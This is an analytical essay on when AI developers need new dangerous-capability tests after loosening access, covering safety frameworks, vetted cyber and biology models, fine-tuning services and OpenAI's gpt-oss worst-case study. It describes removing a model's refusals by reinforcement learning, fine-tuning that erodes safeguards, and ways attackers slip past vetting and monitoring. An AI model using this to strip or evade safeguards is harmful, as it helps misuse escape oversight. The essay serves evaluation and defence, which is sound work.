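| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* (2025) | A significant change in deployment conditions, such as fine-tuning or releasing weights, if the old report no longer reasonably applies | The Safety Advisory Group in ambiguous cases, and leadership on deployment | Test scope, results and reasons for major deployments, with redactions |
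| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) | Reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the risk has failed, plus a six-month check for the most capable models | OpenAI, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group and outside experts where appropriate | Details of its assessments, in system cards or other reports at launch |
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* 3.4 (2026) | Regular Risk Reports, plus updates on individual models between them | Anthropic, though its Long-Term Benefit Trust may request outside review | Risk Reports, with redactions |
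| Google DeepMind, framework of September 2025 | Meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance | Google DeepMind | No fixed list for changes in access |
| EU code of practice | Reasonable grounds to believe that the justification has been materially undermined | The provider, which reports to the EU's AI Office | Summaries, where they are needed to manage the risk |
| California's SB 53 | A new frontier model or a substantially modified one | The developer, under criteria in its own framework | A transparency report, with risk assessment summaries from large developers |
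| Concordia AI and Z.AI (2026) | A material change in release mode, training, architecture or tools | The developer | Nothing binding, though it recommends detailed model cards and evaluation data |

Only OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and the framework by Concordia AI and Z.AI list looser access as a reason to test again. The EU code and OpenAI's governance framework can lead to new tests indirectly, if the developer originally justified the risk by pointing to limits on access. Under SB 53 and Google DeepMind's framework, the need for new tests depends mainly on changes in the model.

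### How much to leave to the developer

Every rule in the table depends on words such as "significant", "material", "substantial" or "reasonable", and in most cases the developer decides whether they apply. Some of this freedom is justified, because hosted products change constantly and most changes have little to do with weapons or hacking. Requiring a full test after every new feature would take staff away from the few changes that might matter.

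Anthropic's early experience also shows a problem with rigid schedules. Its first policy required tests every three months. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round three days late because the teams had used the extra time to improve their elicitation. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. Even so, some of the tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or make repeated attempts, so a company can meet a testing deadline and still learn little.

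It may also be impossible to write good detailed rules in advance. In its current policy, Anthropic says it cannot yet specify which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. It therefore calls for strong arguments instead of fixed procedures, and admits that developers may disagree about what a good argument is. In the long term, it would prefer third parties to decide which developers must provide an analysis and whether each analysis is adequate.

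The main objection to leaving this decision to the developer is that it has an interest in the answer. A new test costs money, delays a launch and might stop it, while skipping one brings no immediate penalty. Outsiders cannot easily check the decision, since they may never learn that the developer made one. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the 2025 version, calls it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" for OpenAI's safeguards against misuse. The same vagueness affects the decision to re-test, because a developer that hasn't said how sure it needs to be can always conclude that it doesn't need a new test.

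Developers may also fail to carry out plans that are not firm commitments. In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. It rated Astra as Critical in September 2026, apparently without having published a new version, though it did strengthen its safeguards and pause some training.

Vagueness in company policies matters more now that laws build on them. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes such frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. A regulator can hold a company to its published criteria, but has little to enforce if those criteria leave the decision to the company's judgement.

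The arguments for discretion are strongest when a developer can reverse the change. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* treats biological and cyber misuse as relatively low-stakes, at least for models behind an API, on the grounds that a developer would probably notice small-scale misuse and withdraw the model before worse followed. That reason for tolerating a misjudgement does not apply to an open release, which the developer cannot withdraw.

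A sensible policy would require a new test before every release of a capable model's weights, unless an earlier test already included adversarial fine-tuning strong enough for open weights. Fixed rules are unattractive elsewhere because they require too many tests, but this one would require few. A developer may change a hosted product every week, but it releases the weights of a capable model far less often. The same rule could apply to the launch of a fine-tuning service for a capable model, with the test matched to the training that the service permits.

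For smaller changes, the developer could keep its discretion but publish a short note whenever it relies on an old result. The note would name the test, list the differences in access and say why they don't matter. Writing it would also help the developer check its reasoning. To reuse its old biology result for an open release, the company in the worked example would have to explain why outsiders' training would add less than 4 points. It would have no evidence for this, because it has never trained the model on biology.

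## Offering fine-tuning or relaxing safeguards on a hosted model

Most changes in access are smaller than publishing the weights. A company might turn off a filter for some customers, give them a version of the model that refuses less, or let them train the model on their own data. It can reverse any of these changes because it keeps the weights, but it can still apply its old test result to kinds of access the test didn't cover.

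### Steps before a hosted change

The company should take these steps separately for each kind of danger, because it may have tested biology with the safeguards off and hacking with them on.

1. Find out which version of the model produced the below-threshold result. If the testers used a refusal-free version with the filters off, loosening refusals or filters does not undermine the result.
2. If the result rested on safeguards that the company now wants to loosen, treat it as lapsed and test a refusal-free version before the change.
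3. Check whether users will get the same weights that the testers had. If the company trained the model further to make it refuse less, the new version needs its own tests wherever that training could have added ability.
4. If customers may train the model, rely only on a test that included training at least as strong as the service allows.
5. Where the model is above a threshold without its safeguards, work out whether the remaining protections are strong enough for the people who will get access.

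As an exception to step 2, the company can keep the result without building a refusal-free version if the model would fall short even with every refusal counted as correct, as Astra did on OpenAI's ProtocolQA test. The model must also have answered the remaining questions as well as it could.

Switching off a filter leaves the model's trained refusals in place, so a model tested without filters may still refuse to answer. When SecureBio tested two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 in April 2026, OpenAI had disabled the biology filter on its API. GPT-5.5 beat every human expert's score on SecureBio's fixed question sets, and a high score still applies however far the safeguards are relaxed. A low score from the same set-up would have applied to the model offered without the filter, but not to a version trained to refuse less.

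It helps to measure ability and safeguards separately. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the team first tested what Sol, OpenAI's flagship model at the time, could do without API-level safeguards. After a limited release, it tested the safeguards with harmless, ambiguous and high-risk biology prompts. If OpenAI changed a filter, only the second test would need to be repeated.

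### Security models for vetted users

In 2025, OpenAI began adding safeguards to its deployed models against their use for hacking. These safeguards can also block legitimate defensive work. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (February 2026) announced a programme for vetted users. OpenAI has since released several models for these users, and has published more testing for some than for others.

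The April model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, had extra training for security work and refused fewer requests. For example, it could analyse compiled programs without their source code. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI says it rated the original GPT-5.4 as High for cybersecurity, but gives no separate rating for GPT-5.4-Cyber. The High rating is a reasonable minimum for both. A finding that GPT-5.4 was below Critical would be weaker evidence about GPT-5.4-Cyber, because the extra training was meant to add ability.

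A refusal-free test of GPT-5.5 would at first have been good evidence about GPT-5.5-Cyber, which followed in May. OpenAI said in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) that it had trained the new model mainly to be more permissive and did not intend a significant increase in ability. In June, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5-Cyber to make it "more permissive and more capable", according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). The updated model scored 85.6% on a test of reproducing known software flaws, compared with 81.8% for GPT-5.5. The difference is small, but within seven weeks the main reason for relying on GPT-5.5's tests no longer held, although the name GPT-5.5-Cyber had not changed.

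By August, OpenAI had two tiers of access. In *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), it describes Daybreak Blue, which gives vetted users GPT-5.6 Sol without the system-level filters, and Daybreak Red, which gives them GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version with further training. OpenAI measured how often each would carry out advanced security requests, such as bypassing a login:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
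|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, filters on | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the filters made almost no difference here, because Sol's trained refusals stopped nearly everything the filters would have caught. But on a different test, Astra completed far more tasks under Daybreak Blue. The effect of removing a filter depends on the model and the tasks, so a developer has to measure it.

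OpenAI tested GPT-5.6-Cyber before launch and rated it High but not Critical. It was better than Sol at turning known flaws into working attacks but worse at finding and reporting flaws, which OpenAI attributes to its shorter reports. On a harder test of attacks on a browser component, Sol did best when each attempt could last 300 turns, but the gap narrowed at 600. A claim that the specialised model is below Critical should therefore take account of the higher of the two models' scores on each test. OpenAI said it would publish a system card later, so approved users had the model before outsiders could read the full evaluation.

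The newest model in the series has no below-threshold cyber result to carry over, because OpenAI rates both it and Astra, the model it is based on, as Critical. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, published on 5 November, introduced the model, which is trained to find exploitable flaws while staying within the limits that researchers set. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that it produced working attacks for 948 Linux flaws, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol using the same software. The case for offering it depends on who gets access and how well OpenAI can supervise them. OpenAI started with a small number of approved customers because of concerns about misuse, as Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, and plans to include everyone in Daybreak Red. The model would stay the same,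 but OpenAI would still need to check that its vetting and monitoring work for the larger group.

### A biology model for vetted users

OpenAI kept one test result and replaced another for GPT-Rosalind-5.5, which it released to approved research organisations in June 2026. To make the model, OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 on life sciences data and taught it not to refuse sophisticated biology questions. The model still refuses malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon.

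OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) treats the three risk areas differently:

- OpenAI ran new biology tests and rated the model High but below Critical.
- It found the model's cybersecurity ability to be at or below that of GPT-5.5, but gives no scores.
- It did not reassess AI self-improvement. It relied on GPT-5.5's result, which was below High, because the new training data had nothing to do with that risk.

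The extra training made the model better at biology, so keeping the old biology result would have been a mistake. On a test about how changes to a laboratory procedure affect the outcome, Rosalind scored 63.2% and GPT-5.5 scored 55.8%. Rosalind also matched or beat GPT-5.5 on five of the six tests of dangerous biology ability, all except virology troubleshooting.

Keeping the self-improvement result was more reasonable. Biology papers are unlikely to teach a model much about AI research, and the cybersecurity finding suggests that the training did not raise technical ability in general. But the Rosalind card does not say how far GPT-5.5 was below the High threshold. If it was only just below, a small unexpected gain could be enough to reach it.

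The finding that Rosalind is below Critical in biology is strongest for customers who use about as much computing power as the testers did. GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses roughly ten times as much computing power to answer, beat Rosalind on some of the dangerous-capability tests, so more computing power might raise Rosalind's scores too. It is also unclear whether Rosalind's remaining refusals affected any of its answers. For the successor, GPT-Rosalind-6, OpenAI added tests on coronaviruses entering cells and on the evolution of viruses that infect bacteria. It had also used both subjects to test Astra against the Critical threshold.

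### Testing the protections that remain

If a model is above a threshold, or might be, the developer needs a safeguards argument for the new group of users. It can test each protection that it keeps:

| Protection | How to test it | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and purpose checks | A red team applies with false credentials or a misleading purpose | Fewer attackers get in |
| Screening of training data | A red team submits disguised harmful data, mixed with ordinary data to count false alarms | Harmful training becomes harder |
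| Monitoring of outputs | Testers stage misuse from approved accounts and record how much the monitors catch, and how soon | Attackers get less help before a ban |
| Withdrawal of access | Staff practise cutting off a customer, including any access through other companies | Misuse ends sooner |

The first three can reduce the chance of harm, while withdrawal mostly limits how long it goes on. A developer can combine the tests of identity checks and monitoring in a rough estimate:

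successful attackers = attackers who apply × share who pass the checks × share who finish before a ban

Suppose 50 attackers apply, the checks stop 90% of them, and monitoring stops 80% of those who get in. The estimated number who get past both is 50 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 1. But people who can fake a credible security company may also be good at hiding what they do with the model. If monitoring stops only 40% of this group, the estimate rises to 50 × 0.10 × 0.60 = 3. The red team that tests the monitoring should therefore be at least as skilled as the attackers who could pass the checks.

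A larger programme is also more likely to admit a malicious user. In April 2026, Anthropic was giving about 40 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), while OpenAI was expanding its programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. If one in every 1,000 approved accounts were malicious, a programme with 4,000 accounts would contain about four malicious accounts, while one with 40 would probably contain none, although a single organisation may have many employees who can use the model.

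Attackers can also avoid the checks by stealing an approved account. OpenAI responded by requiring hardware security keys for individual Daybreak accounts from September 2026. For its biology programme, OpenAI can ask customers for more documents throughout the access period, which may help if a customer's purpose changes after approval.

Monitoring helps little when the developer cannot see how a model is used. Some customers have "zero data retention", which means OpenAI does not keep their requests and answers. OpenAI warns that it may limit these customers' access to its more permissive models, and that it may have less information about users who reach a model through another company's platform. Such indirect access could become more common. Security companies such as CrowdStrike and Cisco can build Daybreak models into their own products, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders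 a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI learns little about a security company's customers by checking the company's identity, so the argument has to include whatever checks the company itself makes on them.

For Rosalind, OpenAI chose not to use automated monitors that block unsafe answers in real time. It still monitors for misuse and can revoke access, but by then an approved user may already have the answer. A safety case should therefore count this monitoring as a way to catch and deter misuse, but not as a way to block unsafe answers.

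### Capability tests by fine-tuning services

Fine-tuning access weakens some of these protections because customers can change the model's behaviour. Research has found that fine-tuning can weaken a model's trained refusals even when the host screens the training data. A host that relies on refusals should therefore test them again on the fine-tuned model. If the host relies instead on the model lacking a dangerous capability, it needs to know how much of that capability fine-tuning could add.

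Running a full set of dangerous-capability tests on every customer's model would be expensive. A host can instead test the worst case once for each base model, by fine-tuning that model on dangerous material with the strongest methods and largest budget that the service allows. If the score plus a margin stays below the threshold, the result covers every weaker fine-tuning job that customers could run. The host can then run short checks on individual models to catch unexpected results.

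The test has to cover the kinds of fine-tuning the service allows. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, describes the company's fine-tuning service, Tinker, as a stage between ordinary API access and open weights. Tinker customers can supply their own data, loss functions (formulas that measure a model's error) and training loops (the programs that run the training). This gives them more freedom than customers who can only upload examples of good answers, so a test that used only such examples would not cover everything Tinker customers can do.

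Thinking Machines acknowledges that fine-tuning allows more serious misuse than an ordinary API does. It considers the risk lower than that of open weights because the provider stays in control. The company fine-tuned its own open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, to comply with harmful requests, and found that they gave no help with weapons or hacking beyond what existing open models give. The testers trained the models to comply, not to learn more biology, so the result is weaker evidence about customers who train on specialised biology data.

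The post contains no scores, no figures for the amount of training, and no capability results for models that customers have trained on Tinker. Thinking Machines says it has not yet published a detailed framework for evaluations and access criteria. Until a service publishes capability results for the models its customers train, customers and outside reviewers have little basis for applying a base model's below-threshold result to those models.

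### A worked example

A hypothetical developer tests a refusal-free version of its hosted model with all filters off. The model scores 34% on biology and 72% on cybersecurity, and the indicative threshold for each is 50%. A higher cybersecurity threshold, similar to OpenAI's Critical, is set at 85%. The developer allows a margin of 8 points on both tests. Because of these results, it builds filters and monitoring against hacking but none against biological misuse.

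The developer now wants to help vetted security teams and is considering three ways to do it. The table shows which of the developer's conclusions would still apply to those teams.

| Earlier conclusion | Turn off the cyber filters | Offer a version trained on hacking tasks | Let the teams train the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the biology threshold | Carries over | Probably carries over, but needs a quick check | Lapses |
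| Above the first cyber threshold | Carries over | Carries over | Carries over |
| Below the higher cyber threshold | Carries over | Lapses | Lapses |
| Safeguards prevent serious hacking misuse | Lapses | Lapses | Lapses |

Turning off the filters requires no new capability tests, because the testers had already turned them off for the original tests. The biology total is 34 + 8 = 42%, and the cyber total is 72 + 8 = 80%, which is still below 85%. But the developer needs a new safeguards argument for hacking, based on its identity checks, monitoring and ability to withdraw access. The old argument still applies to the public service, where the filters stay on.

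Suppose the developer instead trains a specialised version, and its cyber score rises to 79%. Adding the margin gives 87%, so the developer can no longer claim that the model is below the higher threshold. The biology score is 35%, or 43% with the margin. Testing biology was worthwhile even though the developer might have guessed that hacking data would not teach the model biology, as OpenAI reasoned about Rosalind and self-improvement. The test took little effort, and a wrong guess would have been serious because there are no biology safeguards. The vetting would not have helped much either, since it was designed to check whether applicants do legitimate security work.

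Fine-tuning access requires more work. The service would let each team train on up to 2 million tokens, so the developer trains the refusal-free version on that many tokens of biology papers. The score rises to 45%, or 53% with the margin, which is over the threshold. With a limit of 200,000 tokens, the score is 37%, or 45% with the margin, which is under it. The developer could therefore offer the service with the lower limit and keep its biology conclusion, as long as the limit applies to all of a team's jobs combined. Otherwise a team could reach 2 million tokens by training the same model ten times in a row.

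The developer could also keep the higher limit and screen the training data for biology. It would then rely on a safeguard instead of the model's inability, and would have to test whether teams could get the same improvement from related material that passes the screening.

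## Testing a model before its weights are published: OpenAI's gpt-oss

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't screen the data that other people train the model on, so it needs to do the harmful training itself before the release and test the result. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss in 2025. Wallace and colleagues describe most of the steps in enough detail for another developer to follow, and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the company's conclusions.

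OpenAI released gpt-oss as open weights on 5 August 2025 without hosting it first, so there was no earlier test result to reuse. With its refusals in place, the model was below the indicative thresholds for High in biology, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. For a hosted launch, OpenAI might have stopped testing there. Developers of some earlier open models had estimated possible harm from how often the released version refused unsafe prompts, which is poor evidence about a version that someone has retrained. Infosecurity Magazine lists Azure, AWS and Hugging Face among the many platforms that offered gpt-oss at launch.

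OpenAI limited the harmful training to biology and cybersecurity, where it thought fine-tuning could plausibly raise the model to High capability. It left out self-improvement because gpt-oss was not close to that threshold and a little more training seemed unlikely to change that. The testers worked on a near-final checkpoint of the larger model, gpt-oss-120b. They had already tried the method on o4-mini, one of OpenAI's hosted models, which let outside reviewers criticise the method before the main experiments began.

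### The assumed attacker

Wallace and colleagues first decided what kind of attacker the test should imitate. They assumed one with technical expertise, strong tools for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect specialist data, and a computing budget of, for example, seven figures in US dollars. This attacker could do a lot of further training on gpt-oss but could not build an equally good model from scratch.

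To imitate such a person, the testers used the reinforcement learning system that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models. Few attackers would have anything as good. They also ran gpt-oss at its highest reasoning effort during both training and testing.

The assumption that the attacker could not build the model depends more on skill than on money. According to OpenAI, training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips. At about $4 an hour, roughly the rate in Maiwald and colleagues' cost estimates for protein models, that comes to $8.4 million. The attacker would also need training data, experienced staff and money for failed runs. The assumption excludes anyone who has all of these, which is reasonable because a group that can build its own gpt-oss gains little from downloading OpenAI's.

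### Removing refusals

The testers then gave gpt-oss an extra stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded it for complying with unsafe prompts. Its refusal rate on such prompts fell to nearly zero. When the testers adjusted the training settings somewhat, the model maintained its performance on general tests such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, which suggests that the training had not damaged it.

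Wallace and colleagues report results for this refusal-free version separately from those for the versions with specialist training, so readers can see how much of a gain came from compliance alone. If a developer publishes only the final score, readers can't tell whether an attacker could reach it with an afternoon's work or would have to spend a million dollars.

### Training for biology

For biology, the testers trained the model on specialist data and on using a web browser. The released gpt-oss could already browse, but the testers trained the model to search more effectively while it reasoned because OpenAI's earlier work had shown that browsing substantially raised scores on biology tests.

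The specialist data came from several places:

- Public datasets covered graduate-level biology, the WMDP questions on biology and chemistry, DNA cloning and laboratory protocols.
- OpenAI's own datasets included one on tacit laboratory knowledge, which it had created with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific.
- A synthetic dataset consisted of real protocols from the internet into which o3 had inserted errors for gpt-oss to find.

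The testers created the third dataset because early experiments showed that gpt-oss was furthest behind experts at finding errors in protocols. Finding the skill that holds a model back and training it directly is good practice for establishing a worst case. Assembling some of the data took more expertise than a novice would have, so the result should overstate what a novice could achieve alone.

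With browsing, a model could also look up the answers. OpenAI blocked websites that might contain them, used a classifier to look for cheating, and had people review every run it flagged.

The testers also tried "consensus", in which the model answers a question many times and they take the most common answer. This did not improve the model's scores on the tests of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting.

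The tests could also have missed gains from restoring biology data that OpenAI had cut. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of the original training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved several other biology datasets. To estimate the effect, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which has similar general ability but whose biology data was not cut in this way. After the same training to remove refusals, the two models did about equally well on biology. The cuts therefore had little effect, so an attacker may not gain much by restoring the data. But the testers did not try this, and they list further training on the filtered documents as something that might raise the scores.

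### Training for hacking

The cyber version trained on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a program or decodes a file to find a hidden string of text. The challenges came from high-school and university-level competitions and an uncategorised set. The testers used Cybench to decide when to stop training, and kept the professional-level challenges for the final test. This separation made it less likely that the model would score well by reproducing memorised solutions.

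During training, gpt-oss had a terminal with common hacking tools and a web browser. Competitors often publish their solutions, so the testers asked o3 to list every website that contained solutions, repeated the search several times, and blocked all the sites it found. They also blocked pages that contained a challenge's answer or, in most cases, its name. They saw no cheating through the browser.

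Besides the challenges, OpenAI used five "cyber ranges", imitation computer networks that the model has to explore, find weaknesses in and attack by combining several steps. In the hardest, it has to move between several machines and break into an online shop. The testers had no scores from human professionals, but expected that a professional could solve every range and most of the challenges. They regarded poor results as strong evidence that a model lacked essential skills, but good results would not prove that it had reached High.

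They also tried methods other than reinforcement learning. In one, they trained gpt-oss on successful solutions from an early version of o3. In another, gpt-oss proposed several next actions at each step and picked the best. None of these methods added more than four percentage points.

### Choosing comparison models

A raw score is hard to interpret without other models or people to compare it with, so the testers compared gpt-oss mainly with o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below High capability. They used a refusal-free version of o3 for the biology tests. They used the ordinary version for the hacking tests because it refused only 0.7% of the time.

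OpenAI also tested three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, to see what gpt-oss would add to what people could already download. None of them had the same malicious fine-tuning as gpt-oss, so OpenAI probably underestimated what an attacker could get from them. The comparison with o3 is more conservative, because gpt-oss had extra biology training that o3 lacked.

### Results

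The table gives the main results for the fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss.

| Test | Task | Human baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | Explain how to fix 108 faulty published protocols | 54% (experts' consensus) and 42% (median expert) | Below both |
| TroubleshootingBench | Find errors in 52 unpublished protocols | 36.4% (80th percentile of 12 experts) | Below |
| Tacit knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions on hands-on skills | 80% (experts' consensus) and 63% (80th percentile) | Between the two |
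| SecureBio's four tests | Answer questions on pathogens, laboratory methods, virology and rare expertise | 22% on the original virology test (average expert) | About level with o3 on average |
| Professional hacking challenges | Solve each challenge in up to 12 attempts | None | 3 points below o3 |
| Cyber ranges | Complete an attack on an imitation network | None | 0% without hints |

OpenAI created TroubleshootingBench for this study. Scientists with PhDs wrote down procedures they had used themselves that were not available online, then described what would happen if someone made a particular mistake. A model therefore cannot do well by recalling published answers, as it might on ProtocolQA. On both tests, o3 scored highest of the models but below the expert baseline.

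The model card and the paper differ on two details. Wallace and colleagues report that the fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on tacit knowledge, while OpenAI reports that o3 scored higher. Wallace and colleagues also report that models could solve cyber ranges only with hints, but according to the card, no model solved any range even with hints. The results may differ because Wallace and colleagues tested a near-final checkpoint of gpt-oss and OpenAI tested the release version. The difference over hints is relevant to attackers who could plan a break-in themselves and want a model to carry it out.

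On the professional challenges, the testers estimated how many attempts gpt-oss would need to solve 75% of them. They fitted this curve to its results:

percentage solved after k attempts = 100 × (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α))

Here p is the chance of success in one attempt, and α reflects how much repeated attempts resemble one another. If α is 1, the attempts are independent. With a lower α, the model tends to repeat its mistakes, so extra attempts help less. If p is 20%, for example, reaching a 75% chance of success takes 7 attempts when α is 1 but 39 when α is 0.5.

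Extrapolating the curve for gpt-oss gave an estimate of 367 attempts. A well-funded group could afford that many on its own copy of a program, but an attacker trying to stay hidden on a live network probably could not risk them. The true number is probably large, but it may not be close to 367.

### Why biology scores rose and hacking scores barely moved

Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from better use of the browser. The released model had refused nearly everything on Gryphon Free Response, for instance. Neither change helped with hacking, where gpt-oss had not refused any tasks.

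The browser also helped little. Even after training with it, the model did not try to browse in 74% of its attempts, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4%. An online explanation of a laboratory technique may directly answer a biology question, but a hacking challenge usually depends on a flaw in one particular program.

When gpt-oss failed at hacking, it was usually because it was poor at long tasks in general. It wasted time on slow commands, misread the output of its tools, ignored hints and abandoned promising approaches too early. OpenAI had already trained the model extensively on this kind of work before the study, so a few hundred more challenges were unlikely to change much. The data also had gaps, though. It covered cryptography well but contained no real-world attacks on previously unknown flaws.

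The testers acknowledge that gpt-oss might have done better with more than the basic tools it had. Other researchers had improved results with software that tracks progress and hands parts of a task to other agents.

### From test scores to "below High"

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, rather than Wallace and colleagues, made the final judgement. It concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High capability in biology or cybersecurity even after the fine-tuning.

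The evidence at the time was strong that the model fell below the High threshold for cybersecurity. According to TechInformed, a model rated High could develop working remote attacks through unknown flaws in well-defended systems, or give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions. A model that cannot finish an easy practice network unaided is far from being able to do either.

The biology conclusion is harder to assess. The direct evidence is that gpt-oss scored below experts on ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench. Troubleshooting matters because experiments often go wrong, and a novice who cannot find out why may get no further. But the High threshold concerns help for novices, and a model could do worse than a good virologist and still be very useful to someone who has never worked with viruses. Scores from novices working with and without the model would make these results easier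 to interpret.

Written questions also don't test hands-on lab skill. A person can know what a protocol requires and still contaminate a sample through poor handling. The tests could therefore overstate how much a model would help a novice, or miss the kinds of help that would matter most.

The other argument relies on o3:

fine-tuned gpt-oss ≤ o3 < High

The left-hand side comes from measurements and holds on most of the tests. The right-hand side is a judgement the Safety Advisory Group made in April 2025, when OpenAI launched o3 as a hosted model. By using o3 as a reference point, OpenAI avoids having to say exactly what score counts as High, but any doubt about the judgement on o3 also applies to gpt-oss.

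### How far below High was o3?

In o3's system card, OpenAI wrote that several biology tests showed its models "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats". It expected models to cross that threshold in the near future.

METR, which reviewed the methods of the gpt-oss study, noted that o3 had beaten expert baselines on three of the four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. That count depends on the baseline. On the tacit knowledge test, o3 beat the 80th percentile of experts (63%) but not their consensus answers (80%). OpenAI used the 80th percentile as the indicative threshold for TroubleshootingBench. If it had done the same for tacit knowledge, both o3 and gpt-oss would have exceeded the threshold.

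The meaning of ProtocolQA's 54% is unclear. OpenAI calls it the experts' consensus score in the model card, while Wallace and colleagues describe it as the 80th percentile. Every model scored below 54%, so the discrepancy does not change the result, but it would matter to anyone applying the same standard to another model.

A bigger problem is how OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent, a hosted product that could browse the web and use a computer. OpenAI launched it in July 2025, less than three weeks before gpt-oss, and treated it as High in biology. It said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm, but had chosen to be cautious. *ChatGPT Agent*, a review published the following week, examined OpenAI's tests and found that the product performed about as well as o3 on them. Two days after releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and treated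 its reasoning model as High for the same reason.

These decisions can be consistent. ChatGPT Agent came with tools that might make it more useful than its test scores suggested, and treating a model as High out of caution does not mean it has reached High. The fine-tuned gpt-oss also scored below o3 on most of the biology tests.

But a developer gives up much less by being cautious with a hosted model. OpenAI could treat ChatGPT Agent as High, turn on more safeguards and still launch it. Treating gpt-oss as High would probably have meant keeping the weights private, since the required safeguards would not have worked on downloaded copies. A developer therefore has a commercial reason to be less cautious about an open release, even though being unable to withdraw it is a reason for more caution.

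A developer can test a new model against both the strongest model it considers below a threshold and the weakest one it treats as above, to show which of the two the new model resembles. The gpt-oss study made only the first comparison. A direct comparison with ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI treated as above the threshold, would have helped, because the case for release would have been much stronger if the fine-tuned model had proved far weaker.

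### An outside estimate

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thought OpenAI's tests did not rule out High in biology. He estimated about a 25% chance that gpt-oss would in retrospect fit the description of High, and about a 35% chance that o3 would. He considered the elicitation reasonable for a low to moderate effort.

His two numbers show how little the comparison with o3 can settle. Suppose gpt-oss could be High only if o3 was too, as OpenAI's ordering of the models implies. Then, if o3 did turn out to be High, the chance that gpt-oss was as well would be

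0.25 / 0.35 ≈ 0.71

or about 71%. On these estimates, most of the reassurance about gpt-oss comes from the belief that o3 was below High, and only a small part from the finding that gpt-oss was weaker. These are one person's rough guesses, but the Safety Advisory Group published no probability to set against them.

Greenblatt nevertheless judged that the release would probably save lives over the longer term, partly because access to such models helps safety research. He also estimated that it might cause around 2,000 deaths in expectation through bioterrorism. Such a figure can reflect a small chance of a very large attack, so it does not mean he thought an attack likely. He tentatively supported the release but was reluctant to endorse it because of the possible deaths. A developer can therefore have a case for publishing a model that it cannot show to be below its threshold, but it then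 has to argue openly that the benefits justify the risk.

### What outside reviewers changed

Before the main experiments, OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to criticise its methods. The reviewers received a draft of the paper and unpublished details of the training data, and could question the researchers for an hour. OpenAI counted 22 recommendations and acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers had marked highly urgent.

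METR made 17 recommendations, six of them highly urgent, and reports that OpenAI adopted nine of the 17. By METR's own count, OpenAI carried out eight in full and one in part. The reviewers' advice led to several substantial changes:

- OpenAI corrected ProtocolQA, an earlier version of which had overestimated performance, and tested all the models again.
- It added the training data on errors in protocols.
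- It introduced TroubleshootingBench as a second test of the skill that ProtocolQA measures.
- It separated failures caused by refusals from other failures.

The first correction may have affected how close the models seemed to the High threshold. In April, one version of o3 had beaten the median expert's 42% on ProtocolQA, but no model did so in the August results.

OpenAI was advised to remove ProtocolQA from its criteria because the test covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. It declined, saying that ProtocolQA provided unique information and that dropping it would leave a major gap. By METR's count, ProtocolQA was the only one of the original four tests on which o3 had not beaten an expert baseline. Without it, the conclusion about biology would have depended heavily on a new test, TroubleshootingBench.

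METR's main complaint was that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for classifying a model as High, such as which expert baselines the model would have to beat. OpenAI first replied that it used a holistic process that takes account of test results, threat models and safeguards. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" (set in advance) for biology and chemistry. It did not share the thresholds, its reasons for choosing them, or how it had registered them.

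Outsiders therefore can't check the most important step. They can see that gpt-oss passed some baselines and missed others, but not whether OpenAI had decided beforehand which ones would count. METR suggests that developers publish their thresholds and keep them the same across models. If new tests make that impractical, developers could give updated thresholds to the public or to outside reviewers before testing begins. Sharing thresholds this way would take little effort, since OpenAI says it already has them.

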